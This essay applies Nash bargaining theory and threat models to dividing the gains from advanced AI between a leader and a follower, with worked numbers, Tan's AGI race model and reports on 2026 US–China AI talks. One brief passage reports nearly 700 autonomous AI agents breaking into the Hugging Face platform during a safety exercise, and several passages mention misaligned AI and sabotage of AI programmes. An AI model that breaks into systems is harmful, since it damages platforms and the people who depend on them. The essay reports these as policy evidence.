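# Disagreement points and threats in bargaining over the gains from AI

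## How the no-deal payoff shapes a bargain

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide a benefit they can obtain only by agreeing. Much of the theory depends on the no-deal payoff, which is what a party gets if the talks end without an agreement. The two parties' no-deal payoffs together make up the disagreement point. A party that would do well without a deal can refuse poor terms, so a higher no-deal payoff usually brings better terms, even when both sides expect to sign and neither collects its no-deal payoff.

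Advanced AI may give states and companies large gains to bargain over. These can be income (profits, extra output, tax revenue), technology (new medicines, designs, access to the AI systems themselves) or security (a lower risk of attack or of a serious accident). Before negotiating, a party can try to improve its no-deal payoff, which is what it gets if the talks fail. It can do this by racing, for example, which means spending to develop AI capability faster than it would if it had no rival. Whether racing benefits the party depends first on how the no-deal payoff affects the division of the gains. The standard account of this comes from the American mathematician John Nash.

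### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to the set of possible agreements, each a pair of payoffs, and the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they make no deal. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and negotiates over its tariff on European goods. The possible agreements are the tariff rates at which the country could join. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country remains outside. Both sides must consent to an agreement, and either can block one by refusing, so neither will accept less than its no-deal payoff.

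Suppose a leader and a follower in AI capability have a total of S = 100 units to divide if they agree. If they do not, the leader gets 20 and the follower gets 10. The surplus is the part of S that exists only because of the agreement, which is S minus the two no-deal payoffs, or 70.

The leader will accept anything above 20 and the follower anything above 10, so the leader's share could lie anywhere between 20 and 90. Self-interest alone does not narrow that range. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) describes the simplest game of this kind, in which two players name their shares at the same time and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. An even split is an equilibrium (neither player can do better by changing only its own demand), but so are 70–30, 80–20 and infinitely many other splits.

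### Nash's four axioms

Nash avoided this problem by asking what properties a reasonable outcome should have. Later writers usually list four. Efficiency means that the parties do not settle on terms if other terms would make both better off. Symmetry means that if the parties cannot be told apart by their payoffs, both gain equally. Scale invariance means that the agreement does not depend on the units or zero point used to record each party's payoffs. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if some possible agreements are removed but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they still choose it.

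The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that satisfies all four. It chooses the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. Scale invariance helps to explain why the rule uses a product. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, where both sides' payoffs change in proportion to the tariff, the solution is a rate of one half. If the Union's payoffs all double, every product doubles too, so a rate of one half still gives the largest product. A rule that maximised the sum of the gains would choose a different rate after the doubling.

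In his proof, Nash sets both no-deal payoffs to zero and rescales the units so that the agreement with the largest product of payoffs gives each party 1. No possible agreement can then have payoffs adding up to more than 2. If one did, a suitably weighted coin toss between it and (1, 1) would give expected payoffs with a product above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one edge on the line where payoffs add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry require choosing (1, 1) from that square, and independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the same choice from the original, smaller set.

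Critics doubt that options nobody takes are irrelevant, as the last axiom assumes, because a party might use them as bargaining chips. Kıbrıs reports that this controversy led to a rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which depends on the most that each party could hope for. This rule also gives the leader and follower equal gains, because each could at best gain the entire surplus of 70.

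### Half the difference

The arithmetic becomes very simple when the parties can transfer value one for one, so that a unit given up by one is a unit received by the other. Let d₁ be the leader's no-deal payoff, d₂ the follower's, and x the amount the leader receives. The follower receives S − x. The Nash solution maximises

(x − d₁) × (S − x − d₂).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, S − d₁ − d₂. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is greatest when they are equal, so x − d₁ = S − x − d₂, and therefore

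x = S/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Each party gets half of the total, plus half the difference between its own no-deal payoff and the other's (a negative amount for the party with the lower no-deal payoff). In the example, the leader gets 50 + 5 = 55 and the follower gets 50 − 5 = 45. Each gains 35 over no deal, and the product of their gains is 35 × 35 = 1,225. An even split of the 100 would give gains of 30 and 40, with a product of only 1,200.

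When Nash wrote that bargainers who can pay each other in money end up with the same money profit, he meant that they share the surplus equally, not the total. The leader's share of 55 is also the midpoint of the range in which it could fall, from 20 to 90. If the leader raises its own no-deal payoff by 10, the bottom of the range rises to 30 and the midpoint to 60. If it instead lowers the follower's no-deal payoff by 10, the top rises to 100 and the midpoint is again 60.

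| Change to the no-deal payoffs | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Surplus | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Leader's rises by 10 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Follower's falls by 10 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Both rise by 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Both fall by 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |

The leader's share rises by 5 units if it raises its own no-deal payoff by 10 units or lowers the follower's by 10. Raising or lowering both no-deal payoffs by the same amount doesn't change the terms of the deal, but it does change the surplus, and therefore how much the parties would lose if the talks collapsed.

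The effect has the same direction under other well-known bargaining rules. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined the best-known solutions and found that a party's share goes up when its no-deal payoff rises and the others' stay fixed. The figure of one half, however, depends on symmetry between the parties. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of Nash's rule for parties of unequal bargaining power. When value is transferable, each party receives its no-deal payoff plus a fixed fraction of the surplus. With a weight of 0.6, the leader gets 20 + 42 = 62. Raising its own fallback by 10 brings it 4 more units, while lowering the follower's by 10 brings it 6, so the stronger bargainer gains more from worsening its rival's fallback than from improving its own by the same amount.

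The simple formula also makes the demanding assumption that the parties can transfer gains one for one. Nash's first example involves no money. Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his. The two figures cannot be compared under the theory, so "half the difference" has no meaning here. Income from AI fits the formula well enough. Security fits it less well, since a state cannot transfer some of its safety to a rival as it can revenue, though it may be able to compensate the rival in another way. The formula also requires both parties to value an even chance of 20 units or nothing the same as a certain 10, which a cautious party would not.

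### Prediction or fair arbitration

The Nash solution can be read as a prediction of where rational parties will end up, or as advice to a neutral arbitrator about which settlement to impose. Kıbrıs attributes the predictive reading to Nash, and most of the 1950 paper supports that, since it describes a solution as the amount of satisfaction each individual "should expect to get". But Nash also wrote of "fair bargains", and an axiom like symmetry is attractive on either reading. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill, while an arbitrator would more likely see it as equal treatment.

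The choice matters little when the no-deal payoffs are fixed, but it starts to matter once a party can deliberately worsen the other's no-deal payoff. The 1950 model rules this out by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to include threats, which are actions a party commits itself to take if the talks fail. Under the formula, if the follower's no-deal payoff drops from 10 to 0, the leader's share rises to 60, whether bad luck or the leader's sabotage caused the drop. Kıbrıs notes that critics have long objected that the theory treats two negotiations with the same payoffs as the same problem, however much they differ in other respects.

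This result is acceptable in a forecast, because predicting that threats will work does not mean approving of them. It is much harder for an arbitrator to accept, because applying the formula mechanically would take 5 units from the injured party and award them to the one that did the damage. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair agreement must first remove the bargaining advantages that history has given some people, and who rejected "to persons according to their threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society and not a contract between two rivals, but his objection also means that anyone who defends a Nash division of the gains from AI as fair would need to defend the disagreement point as well.

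The predictive reading instead has to fit the evidence. Part of its support is theoretical. In an early version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, written for the RAND Corporation, Nash (1950) derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player acts only for itself. Rasmusen offers a more recent model of negotiation, in which each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness brings a larger share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to collapse and leave both players with nothing. The player with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse, and so less reason to push further, which leaves an even split as the only equilibrium. Rasmusen reaches this result without appealing to fairness. In his first example, though, the talks fail half the time, so equal division of the surplus does not guarantee the efficiency that Nash assumed. Other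 versions of the model bring the risk of failure close to zero.

Experiments suggest that no-deal payoffs shift bargains in the direction theory predicts, but by less. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had people bargain against changing opponents with unequal, randomly drawn no-deal payoffs, which both sides knew. Subjects responded to changes in their own and their opponent's no-deal payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts. At that rate, the leader's extra 10 units of no-deal payoff would raise its share by about 2.5 units instead of 5. The shortfall appeared in both early and late rounds and persisted when the stakes changed moderately. A simple model in which people care about the other side's payoff could explain the shortfall, but risk aversion could not. Governments and companies may care less about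 a rival's payoff than two people in an experiment do, so their bargains might be closer to the theoretical prediction, but this is a guess.

### What racing would have to cost

Suppose the leader can raise its no-deal payoff by 10 by racing, and the extra capability has no other use. It then gets 5 more units from the bargain, so racing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5, or less than about 2.5 if the leader's counterpart responds as Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects did. This assumes the follower doesn't race. If the follower also races and raises its own no-deal payoff by 10, the shares return to 55 and 45, and both sides have spent the money.

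A race can also change the total, S. An accident or duplicated work, for example, could reduce it, and each unit lost lowers each party's share by half a unit. If the race raises the leader's fallback by 10 but destroys 10 units of S, the leader still gets 55, the same as before the race, without counting what it spent on racing. The follower drops to 35. If the new capability instead adds 10 units to S, the leader gets 65 and the follower keeps its 45.

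## What happens between states if no AI agreement is reached

Racing improves a state's terms only by changing what the two sides would get without a deal, and the formula takes those payoffs as given. They are hard to estimate for two states bargaining over advanced AI. If the talks failed, today's trade and export controls might continue. The two states might instead race without restraint, sabotage each other's AI programmes or go to war, or one of them might deploy a system that causes a disaster for both. Each of these outcomes implies a different disagreement point, and so a different division of the 100 units. The payoffs below are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

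### Today's trade and export controls

The simplest forecast is that if talks fail, the current situation continues. The United States is usually described as the leader in AI and China as the follower. Washington limits the AI chips that Chinese buyers can get, and according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best they can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the limits, which now also cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China can restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. A trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027.

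If this mix is worth 20 to the leader and 10 to the follower, the deal gives them 55 and 45. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, comes close to predicting that the mix will last. According to the US broadcaster VOA, he said the limited results of the September 2026 summit between the two presidents may already be near the most the relationship can accommodate. The presidents met three times by November 2026 and extended the truce without a major breakthrough, which supports his view.

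However, "today's mix" keeps changing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that things could get worse and that China needs to stop the spiral of export controls. A no-deal payoff has to include whatever would happen after the talks failed. If another round of controls reduced the follower's payoff by 4 units and the leader's by 1 unit through lost sales, the leader's no-deal payoff would be 19 and the follower's 6, and the leader's share of a deal would rise to 56.5.

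### An unrestrained race

Without an agreement, each state might develop AI as fast as it can, and most of the benefit might go to whichever first reaches a decisive capability. On 20 November US President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States must stay ahead. In September China's foreign ministry also rejected American AI companies' calls to slow development and warned against spreading panic, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, in *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”*).

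These statements are good evidence that both governments would keep racing without a deal, but weaker evidence that the winner would take everything. A politician who wants support for a race has reason to exaggerate the benefits of winning.

Suppose the winner of the race gets 30 and the loser gets nothing. If the leader has a two-in-three chance of winning, the no-deal payoffs are again 20 and 10, and the deal is 55–45. If its chance is 80%, the payoffs are 24 and 6, and the deal is 59–41. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the leader's chance raises its no-deal payoff by 3 units and lowers the follower's by 3, so the leader gets 3 more in the deal. With a prize of 90, it would get 9 more. A small change in the leader's chance of winning can therefore shift the deal a lot if the prize is very large.

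### Sabotage or war

A state that expects to lose such a race might try to stop it, for example by attacking the leader's data centres or corrupting its models. Suppose this leads to retaliation and leaves each side with 5 if there is no deal. The surplus from a deal grows to 90, and the deal becomes an even split. The follower gets better terms because sabotage would reduce the leader's no-deal payoff by 15 and its own by only 5. The follower might therefore want sabotage to look likely, so sabotage could be one of the threats that the parties choose in Nash's later theory. The split is even because both sides would have the same no-deal payoff after the sabotage. If better defences left the leader with 10 and the follower with 2, the deal would be 54–46 in the leader's favour.

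The evidence for this outcome is thinner than for the other two. Bessent attributes AI-based attacks to Chinese models, but VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. No government ordered that attack, but it shows that AI systems can carry out some of the tasks involved in sabotage, and that one state could mistake another's accident for an attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. Any estimate of the probability of war in this calculation is therefore close to a guess.

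### A shared catastrophe

A race could also end in a disaster that leaves neither side with anything. If it has a 30% chance of destroying everything, each party keeps only 70% of its expected payoff, so 20 and 10 become 14 and 7. The surplus is then 79 and the deal gives the leader 53.5 and the follower 46.5. More generally, with a probability p of total loss, the leader gets

50 + (1 − p) × 5.

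If a danger cuts both states' no-deal payoffs by the same proportion, the leader's advantage shrinks because its larger payoff falls by more. Here the leader's payoff falls by 6 and the follower's by 3.

| No-deal outcome | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Surplus | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's controls continue | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Race for a prize of 30, leader wins with 80% chance | 24 | 6 | 70 | 59 | 41 |
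| Mutual sabotage | 5 | 5 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Race worth 20 and 10, with a 30% chance of total loss | 14 | 7 | 79 | 53.5 | 46.5 |

A catastrophe might be worse than getting nothing. If it reduced each side's payoff by 100 units, a 30% chance of it would lower both no-deal payoffs by a further 30, to −16 and −23. Because the extra loss is equal, the deal would still be 53.5–46.5, but the surplus would rise from 79 to 139. These figures assume that the agreement removes the danger. If the deal left a 10% chance of total loss, its expected value would be 90, and the parties would get 48.5 and 41.5.

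Both governments talk about shared danger. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for cooperation to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither Xi's call nor the 2023 statement includes a probability, and the 30% used here is arbitrary.

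States don't know which of these outcomes would follow if they reached no deal. If each state values a gamble at its average payoff, the agreed division is the average of the divisions that each outcome would produce on its own. For example, an even chance of today's controls or mutual sabotage gives average no-deal payoffs of 12.5 and 7.5, which lead to a deal of 52.5–47.5.

### Why shared ruin might not stop a race

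The economist David Tan argues that even a very large danger may not make both states hold back without an agreement. His model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026; first released in December 2025 and since revised), describes two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. Both states are risk-neutral, so each values a gamble at its average payoff. Whichever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, nearly all of which goes to the first mover. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses R. π rises with the time spent on safety research before deployment, but each further year adds less.

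If the second mover gets no share of V at all, the expected payoffs are

first mover: πV − (1 − π)R − I

second mover: −(1 − π)R.

A state prefers to move first whenever the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition reduces to πV > I and the decision does not depend on R.

Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 7, and a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100. Each state then wants to deploy first whenever V exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (7 + 30)/0.7, or about 53. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where states rush to deploy although they expect to lose by it. If V is 40, the first mover expects −9 and the second −30, so each state would rather deploy than let its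 rival do so.

Doubling the cost of catastrophe to 200 lowers these payoffs to −39 and −60. The gap between them is still 21, so the incentive to go first is as strong as before. The upper end of the suicide region meanwhile rises from about 53 to 96. A worse disaster does not deter anyone and widens the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss. (Tan's formal statement of this result subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the result holds once the sign is corrected.)

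In nuclear deterrence, a state can avoid the disaster by waiting, whereas in Tan's AGI race a state that waits still suffers if its rival's system fails. If neither nuclear power launches a first strike, both survive and the payoff from holding back is roughly zero. A first strike is then worthwhile only if πV − (1 − π)R − I > 0, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. With the same numbers, V would have to exceed 53, and because R stays in the condition, this threshold rises with the cost of war.

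Whether a state races or waits depends largely on what it expects its rival to do if it waits. Tan discusses an opposing result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each state has to take its rival's acceleration as given.

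Even in a race already under way, the size of the disaster cancels out of a state's decision only if the rival would deploy a system that is just as dangerous. Suppose that when one state waits, the other feels less pressure and does more safety research, which raises the chance of a safe system from 70% to 90%. With R at 100 and V at 40, waiting gives −10 and deploying −9, so the state narrowly prefers to deploy. With R at 200, waiting gives −20 and deploying −39, so the larger disaster deters the state from deploying. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. This is consistent with the model, but also with governments not believing the warnings.

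Shared danger still matters to a negotiation in the model. When V is 40, an enforceable agreement not to deploy would give both states zero, which is better than −9 or −30. The worse the catastrophe, the more both would gain from such an agreement, although without an agreement a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow them down. Sharing the prize would also help, and Tan proposes this alongside making developers liable for the harm they cause. With the original numbers (R at 100), the suicide region disappears if the second mover is guaranteed about 45% of V.

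### When the two sides expect different no-deal outcomes

The divisions so far assume that both parties agree on what each would get without a deal. Suppose the leader thinks it would get 40 without a deal and the follower 10, while the follower thinks it would get 30 and the leader 20. If each applies Nash's formula to its own forecast, the leader claims 65 and the follower 55, which add up to more than the 100 available. A deal is still possible, because the leader would accept anything above 40 and the follower anything above 30, but at least one of them has to accept less than it claimed.

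Larger errors can rule out a deal altogether. Suppose a deal would give two states 100 units to divide, while a race would give the winner 90 and the loser nothing. The leader puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it rejects any offer below 63. The follower puts its own chance at 50%, so it rejects any offer below 45. Together they require 108 units, which is more than the deal provides. They can't both be right, because their chances of winning add up to 120%. If they agreed on the odds, whatever those were, their expected payoffs without a deal would add up to 90, leaving a surplus of 10 to share.

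This problem arises only when having no deal looks nearly as good as having one. If the race were for a prize of 30, each side could be certain of winning and they would still require only 60 between them. A danger that both sides recognise can also make a deal possible again. If both accept that the race for 90 has a 30% chance of destroying everything, the leader's minimum falls to 44.1 and the follower's to 31.5.

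Disagreement about the danger can instead encourage a race. In a variant of Tan's model, each state believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an added benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals R multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a state thinks its system has a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's 60%, and R is 100, the premium is 10. This exceeds the deployment cost of 7, so the state would go first even if AGI had no economic value. In this case, the more a state fears disaster, the more eager it is to race.

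American and Chinese views of the race could well differ in this way. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and Trump said that the United States was leading in AI by a lot. McGuire agrees that the United States is ahead, but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has also acknowledged that China could manage without American chips, saying in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that if the United States doesn't sell them, "they'll make them themselves". Such statements are unreliable evidence of what either government privately expects, since sounding confident about how one would do without a deal is a common bargaining tactic.

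Talks can correct some of these errors. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argue AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A government that learns its rival is closer than it thought should lower its estimate of its own no-deal payoff. It might also learn that the rival is weaker than it thought, and ask for more.

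### The US–China talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI accidents, testing and military use, but they are not yet negotiating over how to divide the gains from AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in the United States in September as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session.

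Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. As Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the fact sheet does not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to tell each other about.

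The White House also wanted to limit how far the dialogue could go. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If that remains the American position, it rules out many of the broader agreements the two states might otherwise consider.

In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the United States and China would next share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He added that the two countries would continue to compete. Six days later the Commerce Department issued new chip restrictions, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

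Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to settle what counts as a major military action.

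It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. The website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, evidently of November. The presidents touched on AI when they spoke in Shenzhen, but that conversation was separate from the session.

American officials describe their position without a deal as strong. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which they can do without China's consent. Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This suggests he expects strict rules to cost the United States much more than it would gain from them.

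Analysts describe China's position as weaker, and more dependent on what Washington does next. Garcia Herrero advises Beijing to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of the administration and to hold off on renewed rare-earth controls, because they would wreck the truce. On her account, China's position without an agreement worsens each time Washington adds a restriction. But Bessent says China has ordered few H200 chips while it tries to build its own. If that effort succeeds, American export controls will do less to lower China's no-deal payoff, and the United States will lose some of its bargaining advantage.

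## Nash's model of chosen threats

Washington can tighten or loosen its export controls, so it partly decides what China would get without a deal. Beijing has similar power over American manufacturers that need Chinese minerals. Either government might therefore choose its controls to influence the terms of a deal, not only for their effects if the talks failed. Nash's 1953 paper models such choices.

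### From threats to terms

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model as a two-stage game. In the first stage, each party independently commits to a threat, and the two threats determine what each would get without a deal. In the second stage, the parties divide the gains by the Nash bargaining solution, using those no-deal payoffs as the disagreement point. Both know this in advance, so each chooses the threat that gives it the best final share, given the other's threat. The threat point is the disagreement point that results when neither can do better by changing its own threat. The parties then reach a deal, so neither carries out its threat.

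Nash also gave a reason to expect the second stage to end this way. Each party names the share it wants, as in Rasmusen's simplest game, where infinitely many splits are equilibria. Nash then assumed that the parties are slightly uncertain which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibria converge on a single division, the Nash bargaining solution.

Nash assumed that the parties could discuss the situation and agree on a joint plan that would be enforced. Their threats must be just as binding, so that no party can drop its threat if the talks fail.

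### A contest over the difference

When the parties can transfer value one for one, the leader receives half of the total, S, plus half the difference between the two no-deal payoffs, d₁ − d₂. Threats don't change S, so the leader wants the difference as large as possible and the follower wants it as small as possible. Whatever one side gains in the final division, the other loses, so the threat stage is a zero-sum game over this difference. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) credit this simplification to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

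John von Neumann had already solved zero-sum games for two players in 1928. Every such game with a finite number of options has a value, D. In the threat game, this means that the leader has a threat that keeps the difference at D or higher whatever the follower threatens, and the follower has one that keeps it at D or lower whatever the leader threatens. A threat may involve chance, such as a commitment to cut off trade with a probability of one third. The final payoffs are

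leader: S/2 + D/2

follower: S/2 − D/2.

In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players can share 3 units if they cooperate. They look equally strong, since each can guarantee itself an average of 0 if they do not cooperate. But the first player has an action that always leaves it 1 unit ahead of the second, with payoffs of either 2 and 1 or −1 and −2. D is therefore 1, and the players get 2 and 1 instead of 1.5 each. The first player gains from being able to stay ahead, even though using that action could leave both players with a loss.

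If value is not transferable, the parties cannot reduce the contest to the difference between their disagreement payoffs, but their interests in the threat stage are still opposed. The second stage always produces an efficient agreement, so a change in threats that raises one party's final payoff must lower the other's. Nash proved that equilibrium threats exist in this general case and that the final payoffs are unique. Each party may have several equilibrium threats, but every pairing of them gives the same final payoffs.

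### Cutting off technology trade

Suppose the leader and the follower can each keep or cut their technology trade if the talks fail. A deal is still worth 100.

| Action if talks fail | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Difference | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep trading | 20 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Only the leader cuts | 15 | 0 | 15 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
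| Only the follower cuts | 8 | 5 | 3 | 51.5 | 48.5 |
| Both cut | 4 | −3 | 7 | 53.5 | 46.5 |

The leader does better by threatening to cut whatever the follower does, because this raises the difference from 10 to 15 if the follower keeps trading and from 3 to 7 if the follower cuts. The follower wants a small difference, and threatening to cut lowers it from 10 to 3 if the leader keeps trading and from 15 to 7 if the leader cuts. Both therefore threaten to cut. The threat point is 4 for the leader and −3 for the follower, so D is 7, and the deal gives the leader 53.5 and the follower 46.5.

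A threat improves a party's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the party making it. If the leader has already threatened to cut, the follower's threat adds 3 units to its own loss and 11 to the leader's, which raises the follower's share by 4 units. The follower ends up 1.5 units better off than if neither side could make threats, and the leader 1.5 units worse off. The leader's higher no-deal payoff does not make it better at threatening, and here the leader has more trade to lose.

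Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, restates two axioms that Nash used to justify the threat point. Under the first, removing some of a party's possible threats never helps that party. For example, the leader's share here would drop from 53.5 to 51.5 if it could not cut trade. Under the second, for each party, there is some way to limit both sides to one threat each without making that party better off. Limiting both sides to the threat to cut trade meets this condition, because the division stays at 53.5–46.5.

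The threats also make failure worse for both parties. The surplus from a deal rises from 70 to 99 because they would have so little without one. This does no harm in Nash's model, where they always agree. Suppose instead that the talks have a 20% chance of failing whatever the parties threaten, and that both would then carry out their threats. The leader can expect 0.8 × 53.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 43.6 and the follower 36.6. Without threats they could expect 48 and 38. A small risk of failure thus turns a zero-sum contest into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by threatening, whether or not the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The leader stops threatening only when the chance of failure exceeds one third.

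### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Once the talks have failed, each side does better by continuing to trade, whatever the other does. If the follower trades, the leader gets 20 by trading and 15 by cutting trade. If the follower cuts trade, the leader gets 8 by trading and 4 by cutting. The follower gets 10 instead of 5 by trading if the leader trades, and 0 instead of −3 if the leader cuts. Each side can work this out in advance, so it has reason to ignore the other's threat to cut trade.

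Reinhard Selten, a German economist, turned this objection into a general test. An equilibrium in Nash's sense can include a plan to act irrationally in a situation that never arises, because a party loses nothing by a plan it never has to carry out. Selten's "perfect" equilibrium requires each party's plan to be rational in every situation that could arise, including those the parties expect to avoid. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* says that excluding empty threats and promises allowed Selten to make stronger predictions. In the trade example, his test rules out both threats, so both states keep trading if the talks fail, and the deal returns to 55–45.

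John Harsanyi assigned such threats to cooperative games, which he defined as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, whereas players in non-cooperative games cannot commit themselves in this way. He gave these definitions at a seminar for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which he shared with Nash and Selten (*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). The model is therefore consistent, but it applies to states only if they can bind themselves.

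Enforcing a threat is harder than enforcing an agreement. At least one party to a contract usually wants a court to uphold it. If talks fail, however, the leader would get 4 and the follower −3 with the threats carried out, compared with 20 and 10 without them, so neither has any reason to complain if both drop their threats. A state would need to make retreat difficult. For example, its legislature could pass a law that cancels chip licences on a fixed date unless there is an agreement, so that backing down would take another vote. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions another method, carrying out part of the threat at once.

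The ability to commit is especially valuable when only one side has it. If only the leader can commit to cutting trade, the follower will keep trading after bargaining fails, since it prefers 0 to −3, and the leader gets 57.5. If only the follower can commit, the leader gets 51.5.

Even a binding threat stops working if carrying it out does too much harm to the side making it. Suppose companies hurt by the export ban could sue the leader's government, adding 6 units to the leader's loss from cutting trade. Cutting trade would then hurt the leader more than the follower, so the leader would drop the threat. The follower would still threaten, and the leader's share would fall from 53.5 to 51.5. Kohlberg and Neyman get a similar effect in a game with many players, where nobody can produce anything without a regulator's approval. The power to refuse is worth a quarter of total output to the regulator,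 but only a sixteenth if an unjustified refusal carries an expected penalty equal to half of the lost output.

### Threats carried out during the talks

Reputation offers another answer to Selten's objection. If a state backs down this year, others may not believe its threats next year, so carrying out a threat can be worthwhile even when doing so harms the state. But if reputation could make any threat credible, the theory would predict very little.

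Abreu and Pearce found conditions under which reputation leads to Nash's division. In each round of their model, two parties choose actions that affect both their payoffs, and they can offer each other a contract that settles everything from then on. If both are known to be rational, a huge range of divisions can be equilibria. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that either party is stubborn, meaning it follows a fixed strategy, such as always demanding the same share and taking the same action until it gets that share. A rational party can pretend to be stubborn, and each side waits for the other to give in.

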